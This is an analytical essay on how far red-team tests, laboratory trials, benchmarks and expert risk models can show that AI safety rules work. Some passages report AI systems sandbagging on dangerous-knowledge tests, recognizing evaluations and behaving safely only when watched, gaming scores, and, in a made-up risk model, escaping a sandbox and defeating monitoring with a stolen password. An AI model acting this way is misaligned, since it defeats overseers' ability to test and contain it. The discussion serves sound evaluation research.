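Suppose testers send a model hundreds of harmful requests and it refuses them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this result should change our confidence that the model is safe. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts, or it is acceptably safe and does so at a lower rate, rp, where r is between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5, the safe model gives harmful answers half as often.

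The chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − rp)^n for the safe one. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The ratio is below one because an unsafe model is less likely to produce a clean result. A ratio of 0.1 raises the odds that the model is safe tenfold. If a regulator wants the ratio to be no higher than some threshold τ (tau), taking logarithms and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p gives the number of prompts needed:

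n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

For a tenfold change, τ is 0.1 and −ln τ is about 2.3. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time and a safe model does so half as often, the approximation gives 461 prompts and the exact formula gives 458. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.01 per cent and the safe model's is still half that, the exact formula gives 46,049 prompts.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Prompts to double the odds of safety | Prompts for a tenfold rise | Prompts for a hundredfold rise |
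|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim in the first row but only the weakest in the second. Kaur therefore thinks critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether go too far. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence about a harm that an unsafe model would produce once in 100 answers, but it raises the odds of safety by less than 3 per cent if the model would produce the harm only once in 10,000.

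A regulator needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Kaur derives τ from the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to the harm of a needless delay. If the release would do 100 times as much harm and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01 and the regulator needs the hundredfold rise in the last column. Because catastrophes are so harmful, a regulator needs more evidence about them than about lesser harms, but each prompt provides less because they are rare.

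These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but people often write test prompts by varying a few templates. If each template has 25 variants and the answers to those variants have a correlation of 0.1, the usual statistical correction shows that 458 prompts provide about as much information as 135 independent ones. The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur does not claim to know the rate for help with biological weapons, and researchers have largely not measured it.

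The paper is a preprint, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. But the mathematics is elementary and closely related to the rule of three, so anyone can check it. Choosing a believable value for p is much harder.

### Better tests or more prompts

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to get evidence if each one barely distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure. If the procedure would find a harmful answer with probability q₁ in an unsafe model and q₀ in a safe one, one clean run has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

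Suppose a skilled team would break an unsafe model in 90 per cent of its campaigns and a safe one in 10 per cent. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, so one failure raises the odds of safety ninefold. Fixed prompts would provide the same evidence only after about 4,400 of them had produced no harmful answers, if an unsafe model answered one in 1,000 harmfully and a safe model one in 2,000.

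A second team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models but also 85 per cent of safe ones, perhaps because it counts harmless textbook answers as harmful. If this team failed to break a model in five campaigns, the odds that the model is safe would rise 7.6-fold, less than after a single failure by the first team. Both teams break 90 per cent of unsafe models, so a report that gives only that figure does not distinguish them. Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the argument.

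An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one campaign. Counting the prompts as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. An independent repeat needs a fresh start, for example with a different team that has not seen the first team's notes.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know to be unsafe, such as a copy of the same model with its safeguards removed. If the red team cannot get a harmful answer even from that copy, its failure against the protected version is no evidence that the safeguards work. According to Kaur, developers often have suitable models but rarely publish the results. Kaur also looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one test that reported the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. A regulator could require both figures at almost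 no cost.

### Models that recognize a test

A positive control can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Chan and colleagues warned that frontier models increasingly do this. Their warning concerned tests for misaligned behaviour, but the problem can affect any test whose result depends on the model's cooperation.

In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij prompted or trained language models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. The experiments show that models can underperform selectively, but not how often they would do so without such prompting or training.

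A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognize the tests. For the skilled team described earlier, one clean campaign raised the odds of safety ninefold. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an unsafe model can recognize this team's tests, in which case it behaves just like a safe model every time. One clean campaign then raises the odds by a factor of only 1.55. Further campaigns add little, because a model that recognized the first will recognize the rest. However many clean campaigns the team runs, the factor cannot rise above 1/0.6, or 1.67, so a reviewer who began 50 per cent confident that the model was safe could reach at most 62.5 per cent.

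More varied tests would help if the model recognized only some of them as tests. Developers could also check a sample of real conversations for harmful answers that the safeguards let through, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. This works better for common harms, since so few users are trying to build a weapon that a sample might include none of them.

Capability scores can also be too high. If the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had cheated without the scoring system detecting it, their scores would have overstated their ability to do the assigned tasks.

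### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Red-team results show what a model will say, but not whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The study had five tasks, which together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

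Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the primary endpoint. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a single post hoc analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. A post hoc analysis also deserves less weight than one planned in advance, because researchers can try several and favour the most interesting.

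This null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. A non-significant result was thus about 64 per cent likely if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 per cent likely if it had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a reviewer who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely would become about 60 per cent confident in "no effect" over "doubled odds". The exact counts contain a little more information, but there were only nine successes in total.

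The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attack harder. But it fixed the number of people who tried. If AI encourages more people to attempt something they would otherwise have thought beyond them, the danger could rise without any change in each person's chance of success.

The developers' safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were turned off for the participants, so the trial did not test safeguards. Its results are evidence of how much harm safeguards could have prevented. They modestly support the view that would-be attackers in mid-2025 lacked practical skills that a model could not supply. If so, a rule requiring safeguards would have had little benefit at that time.

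### Why the laboratory result may not last

Models have changed a lot since the trial. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), counted four new frontier models launched while it was under way. The writer still found the result informative because most of the experts and forecasters consulted beforehand had expected AI to help much more. The writer thinks it suggests a lower risk than benchmark scores alone had led people to expect, though novices who had learned to use the models better might have benefited more.

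A later reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the laboratory work. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for 12 out of 56. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice.

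Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from the models, and say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect, which would strengthen the evidence for a rule requiring safeguards.

AI already appears to help novices considerably with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups were small, with ten participants for the written tasks and 47 for the programming tasks. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so those novices had room to improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests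 that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. This may be the more important figure for a reviewer of safeguards, but it is self-reported, and information with potentially dangerous uses includes a lot of ordinary biology.

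The METR post recommends running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests still predict what people can do. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year at that price would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of the hypothetical $100 million rule. The proposal works only if companies can tighten safeguards after release. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back if a trial six months later reveals a danger.

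*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that trials should describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a single effect. The reanalysis of the notebooks supports part of this argument, since the counts of successes could not show where people had gone wrong. But a legislature deciding whether to renew a rule also needs some idea of how large the effect is, and it cannot get that from a description of ten people at work.

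### What scores and safety levels stand for

Even a large benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Such a test could easily miss an escape through a shared message board, like the one before the Hugging Face attack, unless somebody had already thought of that risk.

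The same review found that 79 per cent of benchmarks mainly or solely reported the share of answers that passed or failed, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm. A model that stopped producing 50 insults but started producing one set of workable weapon instructions would score better on a pass-or-fail count. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm done to people, a problem any proxy indicator can have.

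One proposed adjustment is to multiply the share of requests in a category that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. A model that refuses 99 per cent of requests in a category that makes up one in 20 of all requests will comply about once in every 2,000 requests overall. If it refuses only 90 per cent in a category that makes up one in 10,000, it will comply about once in every 100,000. The adjustment helps estimate how often a model will comply, but a reviewer would still have to weigh how bad each kind of answer is, and answers in the rare category may be far worse.

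Test prompts may also be very different from real requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and attacks would be expected to differ from those. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

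Companies combine results like these into safety levels, which determine how strictly they protect a model. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analysed the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which the company has since replaced. The paper treats a safety level as a measurement of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly, just as an exam grade measures ability. The indicators are test scores, red-team results and how the company plans to use the model.

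A safety level has to be reliable, so that two competent teams would give the same model the same level, and valid, so that models at higher levels really are more dangerous. A regulator could check reliability fairly easily by having two teams classify the same models separately. Validity is much harder to check, because there have been no catastrophes to compare the levels with. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with a surrogate endpoint before anyone has data on the final outcome.

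Levels also rank models without measuring how much they differ in risk. When a company's models move from level 2 to level 3, a reviewer cannot tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold, and a stricter test could have produced the change without any increase in danger. A level assigned to one model also does not cover what people could do with several. Kasirzadeh warns that an attacker might combine models that each tested as safe.

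Under the 2023 policy, the company assigned the level itself, and a higher level brought it stricter requirements. The company therefore had a reason to choose the lower level in doubtful cases. An outside auditor would remove that incentive only if the auditor were independent of the company.

### How a test can refute a safety claim

Tests can prove that a safety claim is false, although they rarely prove a model safe. If a developer claims that nobody can get a model to produce certain instructions, one team can refute the claim by doing so and repeating the result. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for such a finding as one divided by the chance of a false alarm. If testers have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless answer for a harmful one, the ratio is 100. Thousands of refusals provide almost no support for the claim, because the tests would probably miss a well-hidden weakness.

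A single failure does not refute a claim about a rate, however. Suppose an unsafe model would give harmful answers to 1 per cent of 520 prompts and a safe one to half a per cent. The unsafe model should produce about five harmful answers and the safe one between two and three, so exactly one harmful answer is evidence that a model is safe. Kaur calculates that a result with no harmful answers is 1.4 times as much evidence for the same conclusion.

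Developers can avoid refutation by claiming only that their safeguards are "robust". A law could instead require a testable claim, for example that an expert team given 100 hours will get past the safeguards less than 10 per cent of the time. If five of ten independent teams succeeded, the claim would almost certainly be false, because the chance of five or more successes would be below 0.2 per cent if it were true. California already penalizes large developers for false statements about catastrophic risk, so the wording of such claims could have legal consequences.

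A failed test of a safeguard is evidence that a rule was useful if the rule made the company run the test and the company then fixed the weakness before release. A reviewer therefore needs to know when each test took place and what the company did next, as well as how many tests the model failed.

### From the safeguard to the rule

Testers can measure a safeguard's effect by running the same attacks with it on and off. Suppose red teams succeed in 40 of 100 campaigns against the unprotected model and in four of 100 against the protected one. The safeguard has then cut the success rate by 90 per cent, at least for attackers of that kind. Testers need larger samples when failures are rarer. Kaur calculates that they would need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, eight times as many as they would need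 to detect a tenfold rise in the odds of safety at the same harm rate.

Even a precise measurement of this kind doesn't show how much of the safeguard's effect is due to the rule. If the company would have installed the same safeguard without the rule, none of the effect is.

The rule's effect also depends on which models attackers choose. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models. Two already had the safeguard, and the third added it because of the rule. If attackers pick a model at random, the rule has reduced their average success rate from 16 to 4 per cent. If they look for the least protected model, it has reduced the rate from 40 to 4 per cent. But if a fourth company that the law doesn't cover offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers who look for the least protected model will still succeed 40 per cent of the time. The three regulated companies would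 report the same test results in every case.

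## Risk models and expert judgement

Estimating harm from a red team's success rate also requires estimates of how many people will attack, how often they will try and how much damage they will do if they succeed. Probabilistic risk assessment combines such figures by dividing an accident into steps and estimating the probability of each. Engineers have data on many of the steps in a reactor accident, such as how often a valve sticks, but most of the numbers for AI have to come from experts' judgement.

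### A small risk model

Suppose a developer's AI agents try to break out of their test sandbox 20 times a year. An attempt ends in catastrophe only if the sandbox fails, the developer's monitoring does not stop the agent in time, and the target system's defences fail. The numbers in this example are made up.

Analysts use a fault tree to estimate how often a single barrier fails. They start with the failure and work back to its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or". Here, monitoring fails if the logs are missing, or if an automated detector and a human reviewer both overlook the escape. The logs are missing 5 per cent of the time, the detector overlooks 50 per cent of escapes and the human reviewer 40 per cent. If these failures are independent, the detector and the human both overlook an escape with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The probability that monitoring fails is then

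1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24

An event tree works in the other direction, starting with the attempted escape and branching at each barrier according to whether it holds. If the sandbox and the target's defences each fail 10 per cent of the time, the probability that all three barriers fail is 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.1, or 0.0024. With 20 attempts a year, that gives 0.048 catastrophes a year, close to the hypothetical case's rate of one in 20 years.

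The model represents a rule as a change in one of these numbers. If a rule requires more thorough human review, and the reviewer then overlooks 15 per cent of escapes instead of 40, monitoring would fail about 12 per cent of the time.

| Result of one attempted escape | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox holds | 90% | 90% |
| Sandbox fails, monitoring stops the agent | 7.6% | 8.8% |
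| Sandbox and monitoring fail, target's defences hold | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| All three fail | 0.24% | 0.12% |

The rule has halved the expected number of catastrophes, to 0.024 a year. An auditor could measure the change in human review within weeks by planting fake escapes in the logs, then use the model to estimate how many catastrophes the rule avoids. The estimated risk would still fall by half if there were 200 attempts a year, or if the sandbox failed half the time, because those numbers cancel out. They cancel out only if the barriers fail independently.

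Suppose that in some sandbox failures the agent has obtained an administrator's password, which also lets it switch off the monitoring and enter the target system. The other sandbox failures are the same as before.

| Share of sandbox failures that defeat every barrier | Catastrophes a year without the rule | Catastrophes a year with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.024 | 49% |
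| One in 50 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 27% |
| One in ten | 0.243 | 0.222 | 9% |

The rule prevents between 0.021 and 0.024 catastrophes a year in every row. But the total risk is five times as high in the last row as in the first, and better human review hardly reduces it. A rule that halved the number of stolen passwords would prevent 0.1 catastrophes a year in that row, more than four times as many. An analyst who assumed independence might therefore have recommended the wrong rule.

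### Checking a model against experience

In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Its median estimate was that a light-water reactor, the most common type, had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year of operation. Critics commissioned by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they could not put limits on the study's uncertainty. Rasmussen argued that the estimate might be wrong by about a factor of ten either way, so the true figure could be from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.

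In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg compared this range with operating experience. Since Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate was Rasmussen's upper limit of 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of melts was 0.75, and by the Poisson formula the chance of having none was 47 per cent. Weinberg could therefore say with only about 50 per cent confidence that the limit was not too optimistic. He could be more confident in rejecting an estimate of 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of no melts was only 22 per cent.

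Weinberg started his count after Three Mile Island, which happened when light-water reactors had run for about 700 reactor-years. The probability of a melt that early was about 3 per cent at Rasmussen's median rate and about 30 per cent at his upper limit, so the accident was much stronger evidence about the estimate than the quiet years that followed. Weinberg noted that the damaged reactor differed from the ones Rasmussen had studied, and that in retrospect this could explain most of the discrepancy.

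An evaluator of a safety rule has good reason to leave out the accident that prompted it. That reason does not apply to a test of Rasmussen's estimate, because he published it four years before the accident. With the accident included, the record in Weinberg's day was one melt in about 2,200 reactor-years, very close to the upper limit.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident did not bear directly on the estimate because the reactor was of a different type. Light-water reactors reached 2000 without another meltdown, as Weinberg had hoped, but three melted down at Fukushima in 2011. Including the earlier one, that made four meltdowns in about 11,000 reactor-years of light-water operation. This rate, about 1 in 2,750 reactor-years, is within Rasmussen's range but about seven times his median.

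But a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of all three Fukushima reactors, so treating them as independent failures is misleading. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives two in 11,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,500. At Rasmussen's median rate, the chance of two or more accidents was about one in ten. The median was probably too low, but the record does not refute it, and the tenfold range has held up fairly well.

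A defender of the median could also exclude Fukushima because Rasmussen's team studied American plants that did not face the same tsunami hazard. Each exclusion may be reasonable by itself, but if analysts exclude every accident that differs from their model, no accident can be evidence against the model.

Weinberg wrote that time "annihilates uncertainty" about the probability of accidents. This takes much longer for the worst accidents. The most severe accident in Rasmussen's study would cause about 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, so five hundred reactors would average one every two million years. Weinberg also thought experience would do less to settle how much harm an accident causes, because nobody can reliably measure the effect of small radiation doses on millions of people.

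An untested model can do damage if regulators rely on it. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, US regulators used a model based on records of past oil spills. According to an article in Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, the model estimated that the largest spill likely from six leases in the Gulf of Mexico over 40 years would be 26,000 barrels. One well on those leases then released almost five million barrels, nearly 200 times as much. The records included no spill of that size because none had occurred in the United States before. The model's low estimates had often allowed regulators to conclude that drilling would have no significant environmental impact and to skip more detailed analysis of particular sites.

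### Risk models for AI

Fault trees are hard to draw for an AI model because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. A pump can fail in a limited number of ways, but an AI system may find a way to reach its goal that its designers never considered.

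The method begins with a broad search for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, means of acting on its surroundings and the areas of society it could affect. They take one at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from the system to the harm, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and write down their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

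Wisakanto and colleagues give up some depth to cover more hazards, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for finding dangers a developer has overlooked. The Deepwater Horizon model failed because it left out the event that mattered, and greater precision would not have fixed that.

The method is less suited to measuring what a rule has achieved. When data are scarce, assessors choose from broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. Suppose one band runs from 1 to 10 per cent a year. A rule that halves the risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent would leave the system in the same band, so the report card would show no effect. If the risk fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, the system would drop to the next band down, and a careless reader might think the risk had fallen tenfold.

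Risk models of particular kinds of misuse can give more precise results. In a pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts estimated probabilities using results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For example, an expert who learns that an AI model can solve a certain exercise might add 5 per cent to the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds in creating malware.

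A larger project applied this idea to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the expected yearly loss from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. The probability of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, which allows for some of the dependence between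 steps.

Because the factors multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in expected loss. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by a quarter, the loss rises to about $49 million.

In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions, partly because estimates from people take so much work to collect. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons and uncertainty ranges. Nine human experts therefore worked on that model only, and for the other eight risk models the researchers prompted a language model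 to answer as five different experts.

In the ransomware model, the language model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The human estimates were also so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the distribution, which means a few very high possible values accounted for much of the expected loss.

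In two of the nine models, AI seemed to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The formula they used for quantities explains how that can happen. If a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest, the average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert gives a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 20, the weighted average is 4.8. Lowering only the highest value to 5 reduces the average to 2.3. The estimated loss roughly halves, although the expert still considers the same value most likely. A reviewer who compares estimates made before and after a rule therefore needs to check whether the experts changed their minds about the danger or just narrowed their ranges.

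The models leave out any new defences on the victims' side. They also leave out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get around most of them. But Murray and colleagues explain how to include safeguards, by adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. A rule requiring safeguards could be modelled as a reduction in this probability, which red-team results could help estimate. In the example above, safeguards that prevented half of the increase would reduce the yearly loss from $49 million to about $34 million.

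Some regulators compare risk estimates with fixed thresholds. Under an approach HSE first developed for nuclear power stations, a risk may be unacceptable, acceptable, or tolerable if the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable. Murray and colleagues hope that policymakers will eventually set such thresholds for AI in terms of expected harm. At present, a tenfold difference between two groups' estimates could easily put the same AI system on opposite sides of a threshold.

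### How to question experts

When experts estimate a number together in an open meeting, whoever speaks first or has the highest status has too much influence. Structured elicitation procedures are meant to reduce this problem. In a Delphi study, for example, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually without knowing who gave which answer.

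Murray and colleagues used a variant that includes an open discussion. Each expert privately gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and the probability that the truth lay within the range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and privately gave a second set of estimates. The discussion can correct misunderstandings. One expert, for example, gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for a world without AI help, apparently having overlooked that value.

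Experts who agree after several rounds may still be wrong, because they may have read the same papers or given way to the majority. They also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This tests consistency, and Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts could still be far from the truth.

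To test an expert's accuracy, analysts need questions with known answers. An expert is well calibrated if events they consider 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts mix the questions they care about with others from the same field whose answers they know but the experts do not. Suppose an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, and five out of ten known answers fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Analysts can then give that expert's other estimates less weight.

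### Expert opinions about rules

American transport regulators have long asked experts how much difference a rule would make. *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (Aiken and Brumbaugh, 2023) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration evaluated a proposed rule on pilots' working hours and rest. Experts examined six past crashes and estimated the probability that the rule would have prevented each one. For a 2009 crash that killed 50 people, they estimated a probability of 0.5, which counts as 25 lives saved. Across all six crashes, the rule's expected benefit was 51.9 of 112 lives saved, worth about $472 million.

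The method needs only a few accidents, but its result depends on how much harm those accidents happened to do. The experts thought the rule had a 90 per cent chance of preventing one of the crashes, but nobody had died in that crash, so it added nothing to the estimated benefit. If the same crash had killed 100 people, it would have accounted for most of the benefit.

Regulators can also credit several rules with preventing the same accident. The FAA used the 2009 crash to justify four rules, which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 of preventing it. The FAA keeps the sum of these probabilities, here 0.95, at or below one to avoid counting the crash more than once. But adding them assumes that no two rules would have prevented the crash in the same circumstances. If the four rules worked independently, their combined chance of preventing it would be about 70 per cent. Reviewers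 in California, New York, Illinois and Europe will have the same problem if they each credit their own law with a precaution that a company took once for all of the laws.

Aiken and Brumbaugh note that this approach fails when a technology is too new to have an accident record. When the FAA allowed routine drone flights over people, it discussed the safety effects without giving numbers. For AI, experts could at least begin with incidents. They could estimate, for example, the chance that independent audits like those Illinois will require would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

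RAND ran an online Delphi study on AI rules in January and February 2025 (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might give developers a reason to make a catastrophe less likely.

The experts were not very optimistic about any of the categories. They considered most of them uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They found incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within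 five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do better to concentrate on measures that do not need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

These findings are a useful warning against assuming that stricter rules must work better. However, a reviewer cannot put them into a risk model, because a rating of desirability or feasibility is not an estimate of how much a measure reduces risk. Experts may rate an effective measure poorly because they think no legislature will pass it. Illinois passed mandatory audits about 17 months after the study, which shows that the measure was politically feasible in one state, but not that it reduces the danger.

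### Scoring forecasts of events that never happen

An expert's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred is difficult to check. Suppose Anna puts the base rate at 5 per cent a year and Ben at 0.5 per cent. After five years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of Ben's estimate is only 1.26. A single catastrophe in those five years would favour Anna's estimate by a factor of eight, but the rule is meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

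One reply is that experts can be scored on how well they predict precursors. If Anna and Ben agree that one precursor in 80 leads to a catastrophe, but Anna expects 20 precursors in five years and Ben expects two, then observing 15 would be overwhelming evidence for Anna's estimate. But if both expect 20 precursors, and Anna believes that one in 80 leads to a catastrophe while Ben believes that only one in 800 does, the count will fit both views equally well. They would need evidence about the steps between a precursor and a catastrophe, such as reruns of an incident with one safeguard removed.

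Another reply is to score experts on questions that will soon have answers. They could forecast whether a red team will get past a new safeguard within 100 hours, or what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with AI help. Most people consulted before the 2025 biology trial expected AI to help much more than it did, which is a reason to be more cautious about their estimates of biological risk, at least for the models of that time.

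An expert who answers short-term questions well may still be bad at estimating very small probabilities. An analyst would need several hundred forecasts to tell whether events the expert calls 1 per cent likely happen 1 per cent of the time or 3 per cent. With only 100 forecasts, the analyst would expect one event at the lower rate and three at the higher, and chance could easily produce either number at either rate. So a good record on short-term questions makes an expert more credible, but it cannot confirm an estimate of 0.5 per cent a year.

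Some forecasts of catastrophe have deadlines short enough to check directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continued.

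If each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10 per cent chance of happening by late 2030 and they are independent, there is only a 15 per cent chance that none will happen. Five years without any of them would then be fairly strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. But if the risks share causes so completely that either all of them happen or none do, the chance that none will happen is 90 per cent, and five years without any would hardly count against the experts. To make the forecasts easier to score, experts would also have to estimate how likely the risks are to occur together.

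### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis is useful when nobody can agree on a rule's effect. The calculation is

required reduction in risk = yearly cost / (base rate × damage)

The hypothetical rule costs $100 million a year. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $20 billion of damage and that, without the rule, the chance of one is 5 per cent a year. The expected loss without the rule is then $1 billion a year, so the rule pays for itself if it cuts the risk by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 per cent a year.

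| Base rate per year | Expected yearly loss without the rule | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | 10% |
| 2% | $400 million | 25% |
| 1% | $200 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.1% | $20 million | Cannot break even |

If the base rate is 0.5 per cent a year, the rule would have to eliminate the risk completely to break even, and at any lower rate even a perfect rule would cost more than it saves.

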